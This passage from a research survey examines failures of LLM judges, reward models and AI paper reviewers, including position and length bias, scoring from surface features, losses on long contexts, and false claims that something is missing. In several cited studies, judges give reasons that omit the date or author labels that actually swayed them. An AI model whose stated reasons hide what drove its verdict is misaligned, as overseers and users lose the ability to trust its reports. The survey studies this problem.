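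Length had a clearer effect than position. Every model gave higher similarity scores to longer documents, which is reasonable when one altered sentence is a smaller share of the whole. But this could be dangerous in a critic, because a negated conclusion can ruin a paper of any length. In documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. If the cut-off for "no important difference" were 90, GPT-5.6 Sol would miss nearly all of these changes, even though it showed almost no position bias.

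These judges had an easier task than most critics because they could compare both versions of the text sentence by sentence. A critic usually has only the flawed version, so planting errors at chosen positions in a single text better matches its task.

### The order of candidate answers

When a judge chooses between two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Multiple-choice questions show a simple form of this effect. Li and colleagues moved the right answer to the same letter in every question of a standard test and compared accuracy across the letters. With example questions in the prompt and no written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage points depending on the letter. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 points in that setting, but by 8.1 when the examples included reasoning. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points, so a small effect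 in English doesn't guarantee a small one in other languages.

Long answers make the comparison harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a collection of 1,944 judging tasks with expert verdicts. The texts, which include research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews, average 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of judges. To measure the effect of order, the researchers presented pairs of stories and pairs of medical reviews in both orders. They counted a judge as inconsistent when it chose the text in the same position both times.

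| Judge | Inconsistent on stories | Inconsistent on medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent in half of the pairs. An inconsistency rate near 50% may therefore come from a judge with no stable preference between two similar texts, while GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% suggests a strong preference for one position. Thinking made Qwen3-32B less consistent on both tasks, but it nearly removed the position effect when DeepSeek's models had to find a fact. Long reasoning may help a model find an answer without helping it choose consistently between two texts.

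When the researchers measured accuracy, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This cancels out a preference for one position, but it doesn't make the judge read either text more closely. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the result is a tie, and the user still doesn't know which text is better.

### Accuracy on long outputs

Judges' agreement with the experts was low on LongJudgeBench. Across 32 combinations of judge and prompt, accuracy averaged 0.56, and the best combination reached 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on a simple choice between two texts. The researchers also counted a case as an error when the texts, scoring criteria and reference material together exceeded the judge's context window, or when the judge refused to assess a text for safety reasons, so these figures don't measure reading alone. The refusals happened mainly with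 reports on criminal law.

When the input is too long for a judge model, a low score can reflect missing verdicts as well as poor judgment. The scientific surveys averaged almost 29,000 tokens each. When judging their structure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 with the scoring criteria and 0.15 when it also had reference material. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the lower score suggests that many verdicts were missing or were ties. Adding material that should help a judge can therefore make it fail to reach a verdict.

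The researchers sorted the tasks of each kind into four groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, on one of two sets of research reports and on long solutions with an answer to check. On the other set of reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. On stories it didn't fall, and some judges did better with longer ones. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern. The effect of length evidently depends on the kind of judgment, and the same may be true for reward models that score long inputs.

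In one example, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general simulation methods, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max, the judge, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge may have failed to detect how little of the text addressed the question, or it may have detected this and still rewarded the breadth.

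### Finding the decisive mistake in an agent's record

Critics also examine records of AI agents' work, which can run to hundreds of steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can locate the critical error in a failed attempt, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by correct work, would have led to success. The existing methods tested, which ranged from asking a model directly to using several agents, found the exact step in 35 to 50% of short records but less than 15% of the longest ones. The paper's own system, TrajDebug, was more than 20% accurate on the longest records.

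This is weaker evidence that length harms a critic than it appears, because long records differ from short ones in several other ways. One is that they offer more steps to choose from, which makes a random guess less likely to be right. Relative to guessing, the seven models that answered a direct question did better on the longest records than on the shortest. In the collection with the shortest records, which average about nine steps, a guess would be right about 11% of the time, and the models averaged 40%. In the collection with the longest, which records programming work and averages 120 steps, a guess would be right less than 1% of the time, and the models averaged 14%.

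Longer records also contain more mistakes that could pass for the critical one. In a sample of 50 records, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per record, and the number rose with length. The agent later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, so a critic has to follow each mistake forward to see whether it mattered. People also find this hard. Two annotators examining the same record chose the same step 91% of the time for customer-service tasks and 67% of the time for the much longer programming tasks. The 67% figure excludes 24 programming records on which no two of the three annotators agreed.

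Part of the fall may also come from cuts to the text the model received. For the direct questions, Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and each record to 16,384 tokens. A record of 120 steps would then have room for about 137 tokens per step, or roughly 100 words. Raising the limit per step didn't improve accuracy, which was 26.0% at 2,048 characters, 20.0% at 4,096 and 24.7% at 8,192. This suggests that the cuts within steps did little harm. But longer steps use up the overall allowance sooner, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model received the entire record.

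TrajDebug itself keeps nearby steps in detail and shortens distant ones, so some of the whole record remains. When the researchers replaced this method with the plain cut-off, average accuracy on customer-service and programming records fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, a larger loss than from removing either of TrajDebug's other two main components. Accuracy evidently depended heavily on which text the model received, so the fall in accuracy on long records is a poor measure of how well models use text that is in the window.

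### Holding the task fixed

A better way to isolate length is to pad one task's input with text that doesn't change the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming questions in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information needed and the question, and also asked the models to repeat the relevant text word for word. At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the text correctly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

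In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model listed these facts and worked out that x2 is 100. A few lines later, it replied that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. A critic that made the same mistake could quote a paper's bias correction correctly and then object that the paper has none.

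The larger models of that period were less sensitive. With up to 30,000 spaces of padding, GPT-4o lost no more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained up to 8.6 points on one of them. Du and colleagues also tested two small open models with all attention to the padding blocked, but kept the position numbers as if the padding were there. Accuracy still fell, which they took as evidence that length lowers accuracy even without any distraction.

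Liu disputes this interpretation. Blocking the padding leaves a gap in the position numbers that would not have appeared in a model's training. In the secret-code task, blocking the padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same padding visible did not lower it. Long runs of spaces may also be a poor substitute for ordinary text. On general-knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but a similar amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Some of the loss that Du and colleagues measured may therefore come from unusual input. Their essay padding doesn't have this problem, although essays can distract a model in ways that random numbers don't.

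Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. A critic could similarly copy the passages relevant to an objection and check the objection against them alone. But the method depends on finding all the relevant passages, and a critic that overlooked the bias correction the first time may also leave it out of the copy.

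Other padding experiments give mixed results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of irrelevant text before or after a Korean-language task. Some models stayed stable but others did much worse, especially with English padding, so what counts as neutral text may vary by model. Chroma kept its questions fixed while lengthening the surrounding text, and performance fell in all its experiments. It fell further when the text contained sentences that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate.

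The number of items a model has to process seems to affect its performance more than the number of tokens. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) examined prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Performance fell as the number of items rose, but padding each item with irrelevant text changed it very little. A critic that checks 60 claims in one pass may therefore do worse than one that checks six at a time, even if the paper is the same length.

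The effect of length also depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) compared performance at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a much smaller decline in recalling information than in following how a situation changes or learning a pattern from the input. The largest drop was 80%. Checking whether a paper reports its sample size is close to recall, but to check whether it uses the same sample throughout, a critic must follow every exclusion from the methods to the final table. Length is therefore likely to weaken the second check more, even in a model that can quote any sentence on request.

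## Scoring from surface features

Length and position can make a model use a passage less than it otherwise would. Training can also produce a model that relies little on the passage to begin with. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers. If people usually chose the longer, more confident or more consistent answer, the model can match most of their choices without checking whether the answers are true.

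### The pairwise training loss

In the standard method, each training example has a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a person preferred and an answer y⁻ that the person rejected. The reward model r scores both answers, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the preferred answer's lead in score into a probability. A lead of zero gives 0.5, and a large lead gives a value close to 1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that scores all answers equally has a loss of 0.69.

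Suppose people chose the longer answer in nine of ten pairs. A model that always scores the longer answer 2.2 points higher, ignoring everything else, assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of those nine choices and 0.1 to the tenth. Its average loss is 0.33, less than half the starting value. The table shows the lowest loss that length alone can reach.

| Pairs in which people chose the longer answer | Best lead for the longer answer | Average loss |
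|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 100% | As large as possible | Close to 0 |

In the last row, length explains every choice, so a model that also checked the facts would gain almost nothing. In the 90% row, checking the facts could still remove the remaining loss of 0.33, but 0.23 of that comes from the one pair in which people chose the shorter answer. That pair also has the most influence on further training, because the loss pushes a pair's scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(lead), which is 0.1 for each of the nine ordinary pairs and 0.9 for the exception. A model therefore learns to check content mainly from the exceptions. If the person who chose the shorter answer was careless, the model learns nothing useful even from that pair.

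The same arithmetic applies to tone, format and internal consistency. It shows what the loss allows, but a real model may still learn to check content because real preferences depend on several things at once. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a typical discriminative model in which the score is a weighted sum over the final internal state, so whatever that state encodes about length and correctness is combined into one number.

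The loss also doesn't set the overall level of a prompt's scores. It contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any number to all of that prompt's scores leaves it unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examined how this affects selecting answers across many prompts. They trained small models on answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. One version had to match the average human rating for each prompt, and another learned only the differences within a prompt. When each version of the larger model kept its top 30% of answers, the first selected a set that people had rated 0.118 points higher. Yet the second was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. A benchmark that compares only answers to the same prompt would therefore have favoured the worse selector. This matters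 for any critic that scores papers one at a time, because each score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other papers.

### Removing the question

A reward model may not need the question if an answer's appearance is enough to predict its label. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with small open reward models for mathematics. They altered the input in six ways. Three alterations removed the solution's first half, its second half or everything except the final answer. The other three deleted the question, swapped it for another or replaced its numbers with random ones. The researchers scored 32 solutions per problem and measured how much each alteration changed the scores.

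For a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Removing all the working changed them more than any other cut. Among changes to the question, replacing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on simple word problems.

The researchers also had the reward models choose the best of several solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four collections. The Llama models' figures are lower because they chose among solutions from a much weaker solver.

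| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Question swapped | Second half of solution cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 8B scoring steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

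The smaller Skywork model lost only 0.4 points without the question, but selection had added only 2.1 points. The Llama models had larger gains. For the one that scores whole solutions, deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained, slightly more than cutting the second half of the solution did.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the problem. The evidence for the second claim is weak. A written solution usually includes the question's numbers and the quantity being solved for, so deleting the question may remove little information. Swapping the question or altering its numbers did change the scores, so the models compared the solution with the question when they had one, and the question was used text in the sense defined earlier.

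When the questions are swapped, every solution answers the wrong question, so even a perfect judge would have no good reason to prefer one. Accuracy should then fall to roughly the level without selection, as it did. The poor results are therefore not a sign of bad reading either. The study does show that a solution can get a high score when the question is missing, so a high score is no evidence that the question reached the model.

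### Later tests of reward models

Reward models seem to differ in whether they use the question. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and found that one reward model cut its scores sharply while another kept them high, although both ignored changes of style.

A model that resists changes of style may still be vulnerable to other superficial changes. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that score reasoning step by step, using 4,687 chains of reasoning and changes that didn't affect correctness. Scores still rose, and the most damaging change differed between models. The rate of score inflation reached 32.8% for one model and 47.6% for another.

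Newer general-purpose reward models do respond to the prompt, but sometimes to the wrong part of it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B identical answers under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. It also scored each answer slightly higher under the prompt that another model had originally written it for, by about 0.09 points when the prompts differed in race and 0.15 when they differed in gender. This suggests the reward model can detect a fairly subtle match between prompt and answer.

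Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, the models' average scores for each prompt had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.58 with the average human ratings. With the fixed instruction, the correlation was at most 0.15 and as low as −0.03. The models had evidently used the prompts to estimate how good the answers were, although some of the fall may have come from the unusual input. Answers to the same prompt still received similar scores, probably because such answers resemble each other.

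The study also tested two current judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The answers they ranked in the top 30% had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, respectively, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. The rankings clearly reflect quality to some extent, but the result doesn't show how much this depends on checking the content, because a judge that relied on a surface feature that correlates with quality would also beat a random selection.

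### Reward models and long documents

With a short prompt, a reward model can overlook the question and still judge answers fairly well. An answer's appearance should be less useful when the answer depends on a long document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench to test this case. Each item has a question, a document or other context of up to 128,000 tokens, and two to four answers. The model must choose the better answer in 1,000 items and rank all the answers in another 900.

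In a first experiment, four generative reward models chose between two answers on two kinds of task. Most did well with fewer than 1,000 tokens of context, and one was nearly always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at longer contexts. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens.

Ignoring the document can't by itself push a judge's score so far below chance. A judge scores 0% on a two-way choice only if it picks the worse answer or fails to return a usable verdict every time. Tang and colleagues report that models often broke the required output format on long inputs, and that their explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. The near-zero scores therefore reflect both unread context and invalid output.

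Results are less uniform in a broader evaluation on seven kinds of task. The table shows accuracy on pairs of answers for some of the models, including one model before and after the training the paper proposes.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
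| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after training | 65.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 73.9% |

Most models were above 50% at 4,000 tokens here, so the sharp fall in the first experiment is not a general threshold. Gemma-2's context window holds only about 8,000 tokens, which would explain its zeros, since longer inputs could not reach the model in full. The two strongest models did best on the longest inputs, but length alone may have had little to do with the rise because the tasks also changed with length. Summaries and safety questions make up 60% of the benchmark's shortest items, while questions about a single document make up 45% of the longest.

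Another weakness is that Tang and colleagues used automatic metrics, such as the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary, to label which answer was better. A judge that reads carefully and prefers an accurate summary in different words can therefore be marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 37.9% on safety pairs and 37.1% on code pairs, well below what guessing would score, so disagreement with the labels, invalid output or refusals probably contributed.

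The proposed training has two stages. In the first, the researchers select the parts of a long document that matter for a verdict and have a strong model judge the answers from those parts alone. They then train the reward model to give the same verdict from the full document. This provides fairly reliable labels for inputs too long for the strong model to judge well. In the second stage, several models score each answer separately, and training favours explanations that agree with the majority's verdict.

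The first stage raised Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 0.8% to 63.5%, and the second raised it to 73.9%. A model that had learned only to return a valid verdict would reach about 50% by guessing, so much of the first gain could come from better formatting. Discriminative reward models can't make formatting mistakes because they always return a number, and similar training data improved two of them by only about two points. Tang and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the models' high starting accuracy and the modest amount of training data.

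The training fixed more than the format, though. In a separate experiment, the trained model chose the better of two answers to each long prompt, and the researchers used the chosen answers to train a second model. The second model improved on a different test of long-document tasks, but training on a conventional reward model's choices did not produce this improvement. Qwen3-8B, another of the trained models, also made gains but lost some accuracy on short inputs, falling from 81.5% to 78.1% on the standard RewardBench test.

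### Blank and partial papers

Withholding the content is a more direct test of whether a critic needs it. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave three AI reviewing systems a blank paper. Two detected that it was blank, but the third wrote a fluent review that praised a novel methodology and good writing.

The researchers then gave the systems three versions of real papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. All three systems ran on GPT-4o. The first system writes reviews without scores, so the researchers trained another model to convert its reviews into ratings.

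| Text delivered | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

The methods, results and conclusions together raised the average rating by at most 0.23 points. When three other models replaced GPT-4o, ratings based on the abstract and introduction were also more than 95% as high as those for whole papers, and Llama-3.1-70B rated the shorter version higher.

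These averages may understate how much the systems responded to the content. Reading the results could raise the ratings of good papers and lower those of bad ones without changing the average. A better measure would check whether, for each paper, the additional text brought the rating closer to the human reviewers' judgment. But a critic that receives only an introduction should also say that the rest of the paper is missing, because someone who sees only a normal score can't tell.

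Ye and colleagues also found that the systems gave positive ratings to a larger share of long papers than of short ones. This could reflect a preference for length, but longer papers may also report more complete work, and the comparison didn't control for quality.

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on five versions of a paper about anonymity in decentralized computing, each with a different level of completeness. When given only the title and asked about the paper's research background, the model described a system for recognising names in Chinese text, which came from another paper in the same batch. Its answers were nearly the same whether it had the abstract, the abstract and introduction, or the full paper.

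This is weak evidence of a failure to read. An abstract is usually enough to tell whether a paper addresses an important question, so a careful reviewer might also give the same answer each time. The system fetched passages by search, so the model may never have received the rest of the paper.

Both studies used models from 2024, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current critics. Current models would probably recognise a blank page, since two of the three older systems did. Partial papers are harder to detect because they still look like papers. The false claims of completeness that Smyth and colleagues recorded in 2026 models give some reason for concern.

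### Cues that the written reasons leave out

A judge's reasons would be a useful safeguard if they revealed which features had affected the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether they do by adding invented labels to pairs of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. One run labelled the first text as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. Another run swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

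GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. The shift for Gemini was 16 points. On stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Both judges also favoured texts with a human label over texts with an AI label, by up to 22 points. No label appeared in either judge's reasons, which instead cited qualities such as clarity or completeness that the swap hadn't changed.

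*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label, adding labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On stories, a label describing the author as educated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and a recent date shifted Claude 3 Haiku's by 71. Gender labels had almost no effect (−6 to +4 points). With 100 pairs per test, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

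Some judges did mention the labels, but this made their verdicts no more reliable. On explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. A judge's reasons may therefore mention a label that had no effect on the verdict or omit one that had a large effect. Examining the judge's internal activations might reveal influences that its reasons leave out.

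These experiments show that the reasons judges give are a poor record of how they decided. If a judge praises a text for its clarity under one label and rejects the same text under another, a reader can't use the reasons to tell which qualities mattered. The experiments don't show that the judges failed to read the answers, because a judge could read both closely, find them about equally good and choose by the date.

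Explicit criteria don't fully solve the problem. *Omni-Reward* (2025) recorded which answer each judge preferred without criteria, then supplied written criteria and compared the cases where these agreed with the judge's preference to those where they conflicted. Average accuracy was lower in the conflicting cases, by 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are older models, but the result shows that a judge can be given criteria and still partly follow its default preference.

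### When a surface feature is fair evidence

Surface features are sometimes good evidence. A longer answer has room for more relevant detail, and an expert's explanation is more likely to be right than a stranger's. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge has some reason to prefer a newer one if the date label is reliable. Internal consistency is also useful. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, choosing among 16 solutions without the question still raised the smaller Skywork model's accuracy by 1.7 points. Similarly, a human editor who finds ten arithmetic errors on the first page of a manuscript will reasonably doubt the rest.

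This defence works best for sorting large numbers of ordinary answers. It works much less well for a critic, because people need a critic most when a text looks better than it is. Suppose 1,000 papers all look sound and 50 of them contain a serious error. A critic that approves every paper that looks sound is right 95% of the time and finds none of the errors. Training on the score makes the problem worse. If longer answers get higher scores, the trained model will tend to write longer answers whether or not they are better, and length will become a poorer sign of quality.

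Using surface features as a shortcut is fair if the judge stops relying on them when the content supports a different verdict. Testing this takes both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't, as in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. For the second kind, *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites a preferred answer to neutralise its format, length or tone, then compares its lead over the rejected answer before and after. If the lead shrinks from 3 points to 1, surface features contributed to the score, but the judge still prefers the rewritten answer. If the rejected answer moves ahead, the preference depended on those features. The rewriting needs care because shortening an answer can also remove useful detail.

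An edit that matters could, for example, put a wrong number into a well-presented solution. A judge may reasonably treat good presentation as a sign of a good solution, but it should lower its score once the number is wrong. If the score stays the same, the judge either didn't use the number or gave it too little weight. The studies of date and author labels included no such edit. They show that a label can change a verdict, but not whether a judge would still prefer the answer dated 2025 if it contained an obvious error and the one dated 1950 did not.

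## Saying that something is missing when it is there

A false absence claim is a statement that a paper lacks something it actually contains. A language model may make one because the relevant text was missing from its input, because it gave that text too little weight, or because it relied on surface features instead.

Many claims that something is missing don't use the word "missing". Song and colleagues give the example of a review comment that calls a method hard to reproduce because the researchers tested only Gopher, a model that isn't publicly available. The word "only" implies that the paper has no results for any other model, but its appendix reports results for OPT-6B. Similarly, a reviewer who asks whether the researchers tried other models usually means that the paper doesn't report any such tests.

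### One passage against every passage

A critic can show that a paper contains something by citing one passage, but showing that the paper lacks it requires checking every passage where it could appear, including those in the supplement and the code.

Suppose a fact appears in k passages of a paper, and the critic uses each passage with probability r, independently of the others. The critic overlooks the fact only if it uses none of them, which happens with probability (1−r)^k.

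| Passages that state the fact | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Even a fairly careless critic will rarely miss a sample size that appears in the abstract, the methods and a table. It is more likely to miss a calibration step that appears only once, in the methods. If the software drops every passage that mentions a fact before the text reaches the critic, the critic will miss that fact however well it reads the rest.

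Repetition probably helps less than the table suggests, because the passages aren't independent. Cutting off the supplement removes every statement in it. A critic that doesn't recognise an unusual name for a standard procedure the first time may not recognise it the third time either.

### When most "missing" claims are false

A critic that overlooks only a small share of what is present can still make many false claims that something is missing. Suppose it looks for 100 things that a good paper should contain, and 10 of them are missing. It correctly reports all 10, but it also overlooks 10% of the 90 that are present, which adds 9 false claims. In total, 9 of its 19 claims are false, or 47%.

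If a share m of the things a critic checks for are truly missing, and the critic overlooks a share q of those present, the fraction of its absence claims that are false is q(1−m) / (m + q(1−m)).

| Truly missing | Critic overlooks 1% | Critic overlooks 10% | Critic overlooks 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% | 73% |
| 2% | 33% | 83% | 94% |

Within each column the critic is equally good, and only the papers differ. A critic that is useful on rough drafts can therefore be wrong most of the time when it reports a gap in a polished manuscript, where little is missing. These figures also assume that the critic reports every real gap. Critics often miss some, which makes the share of false reports even higher.

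Long checklists make this error more likely. If a critic checks for 20 things that are all present and has a 5% chance of overlooking each one, it has a 64% chance of wrongly reporting at least one as missing.

### The study of Nature-family papers

The most detailed evidence on false absence claims comes from the study that included the air-quality review. In that study, which Kim and colleagues reported in May 2026, 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers wrote about 1,030 of the criticisms, and the journals' own reviewers, who had assessed the same versions of the manuscripts, wrote the rest.

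The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, and had to mark it incorrect if they had even slight doubts. They then rated how significant each correct criticism was and judged whether its evidence was sufficient. For each paper, they also chose the best and worst human reviewer. The last column below shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

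| Reviewer | Correct | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

A criticism can be incorrect without being a misreading. Song and colleagues examined 178 human and AI criticisms that the scientists had marked incorrect with a written reason. GPT-5.5 classified 65 as factual errors about the paper and 92 as errors of judgment, such as unreasonable requests. The reasons for the other 21 were unclear. Two of the researchers repeated the classification without seeing the model's answers and mostly agreed with it.

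Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' free-form comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 categories. The third largest category, with 37 comments, covered cases where the AI reviewer said something was missing that the paper explicitly states. The two larger categories were ignorance of a field's norms, with 54 comments, and harsh or excessive demands, with 46.

A claim that something is missing can also be true and still be a poor criticism. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the laboratory, CERN, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. This complaint was placed in the category on norms.

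The 37 comments are 14% of the complaints about AI reviewers, not the share of AI criticisms that wrongly say something is missing. Even if each comment were about a different criticism, they would cover less than 4% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. But comments were optional, so the scientists may have noticed more of these errors than they wrote about. The categories cover only the AI reviewers' weaknesses, so they don't show whether humans make this mistake less often.

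### Competing explanations

Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the summaries that replace earlier material when an agent reaches its length limit, but they didn't test this explanation. The software's settings make the explanation possible but don't quite match their description. Once the conversation passed a set length, the software had the same model summarise the earlier part, keeping only the first three entries in full. That length was 200 for all three models, apparently counted in conversation entries instead of tokens, so summarising could begin while most of the context window was still empty. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest window, at 200,000 tokens, and an average-length manuscript would fill about 6% of it. If the summaries did cause the errors, a larger window alone might not help. Running the same reviews with summarising switched off would test the explanation directly.

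Other examples in the study suggest different causes. One AI reviewer objected that a paper didn't describe its MRI methods. The paper did describe them, including the scanner settings, but without a subheading, which the expert thought had confused the reviewer. If so, the description may well have been in the reviewer's context window when the reviewer missed it.

A third example is only partly an error. GPT-5.2 objected that SurVIndel2, a program that detects large changes in genomes, hadn't been validated independently of its training data. This was true of the human samples, but the program had also been tested on other organisms. The expert called the objection valid but "somewhat offset" by those tests. So at least one of the 37 comments is about a claim that the expert didn't consider false.

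Wording can make it even harder to tell whether a critic means that something is missing or that it is inadequate. The air-quality review's main claim was that the paper does not "adequately discuss or correct for" the climate models' bias. A critic could defend that wording even after finding Equation 5, by arguing that the correction was too weak. But the comment under the review's quoted evidence stated outright that the paper "does not discuss bias correction", which Equation 5 disproves.

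### What the AI reviewers did well

The same study also provides some of the best evidence in favour of AI reviewers. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by almost 12 percentage points on the combined measure, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases.

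The AI reviewers' advantage was mainly in significance. Their criticisms were wrong more often than the best human's, but the correct ones mattered more. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have contributed to this advantage. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it also made them choose their most important points, while human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and could point out typos.

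Scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods in 45 comments, for reading submitted code in 28 and for catching inconsistencies between sections in 15. When reviewing a paper on using neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the code. It found that a reader couldn't tell which of two formulations the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't check code regularly because it takes so long.

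A critic with these strengths can still often say that something is missing when it is there. It can prove an inconsistency by quoting two passages, however many others it has ignored, and an editor can check both in a minute. When the critic says something is missing, the editor has no passage to check, and even an accurate quotation may prove nothing, as in the air-quality review.

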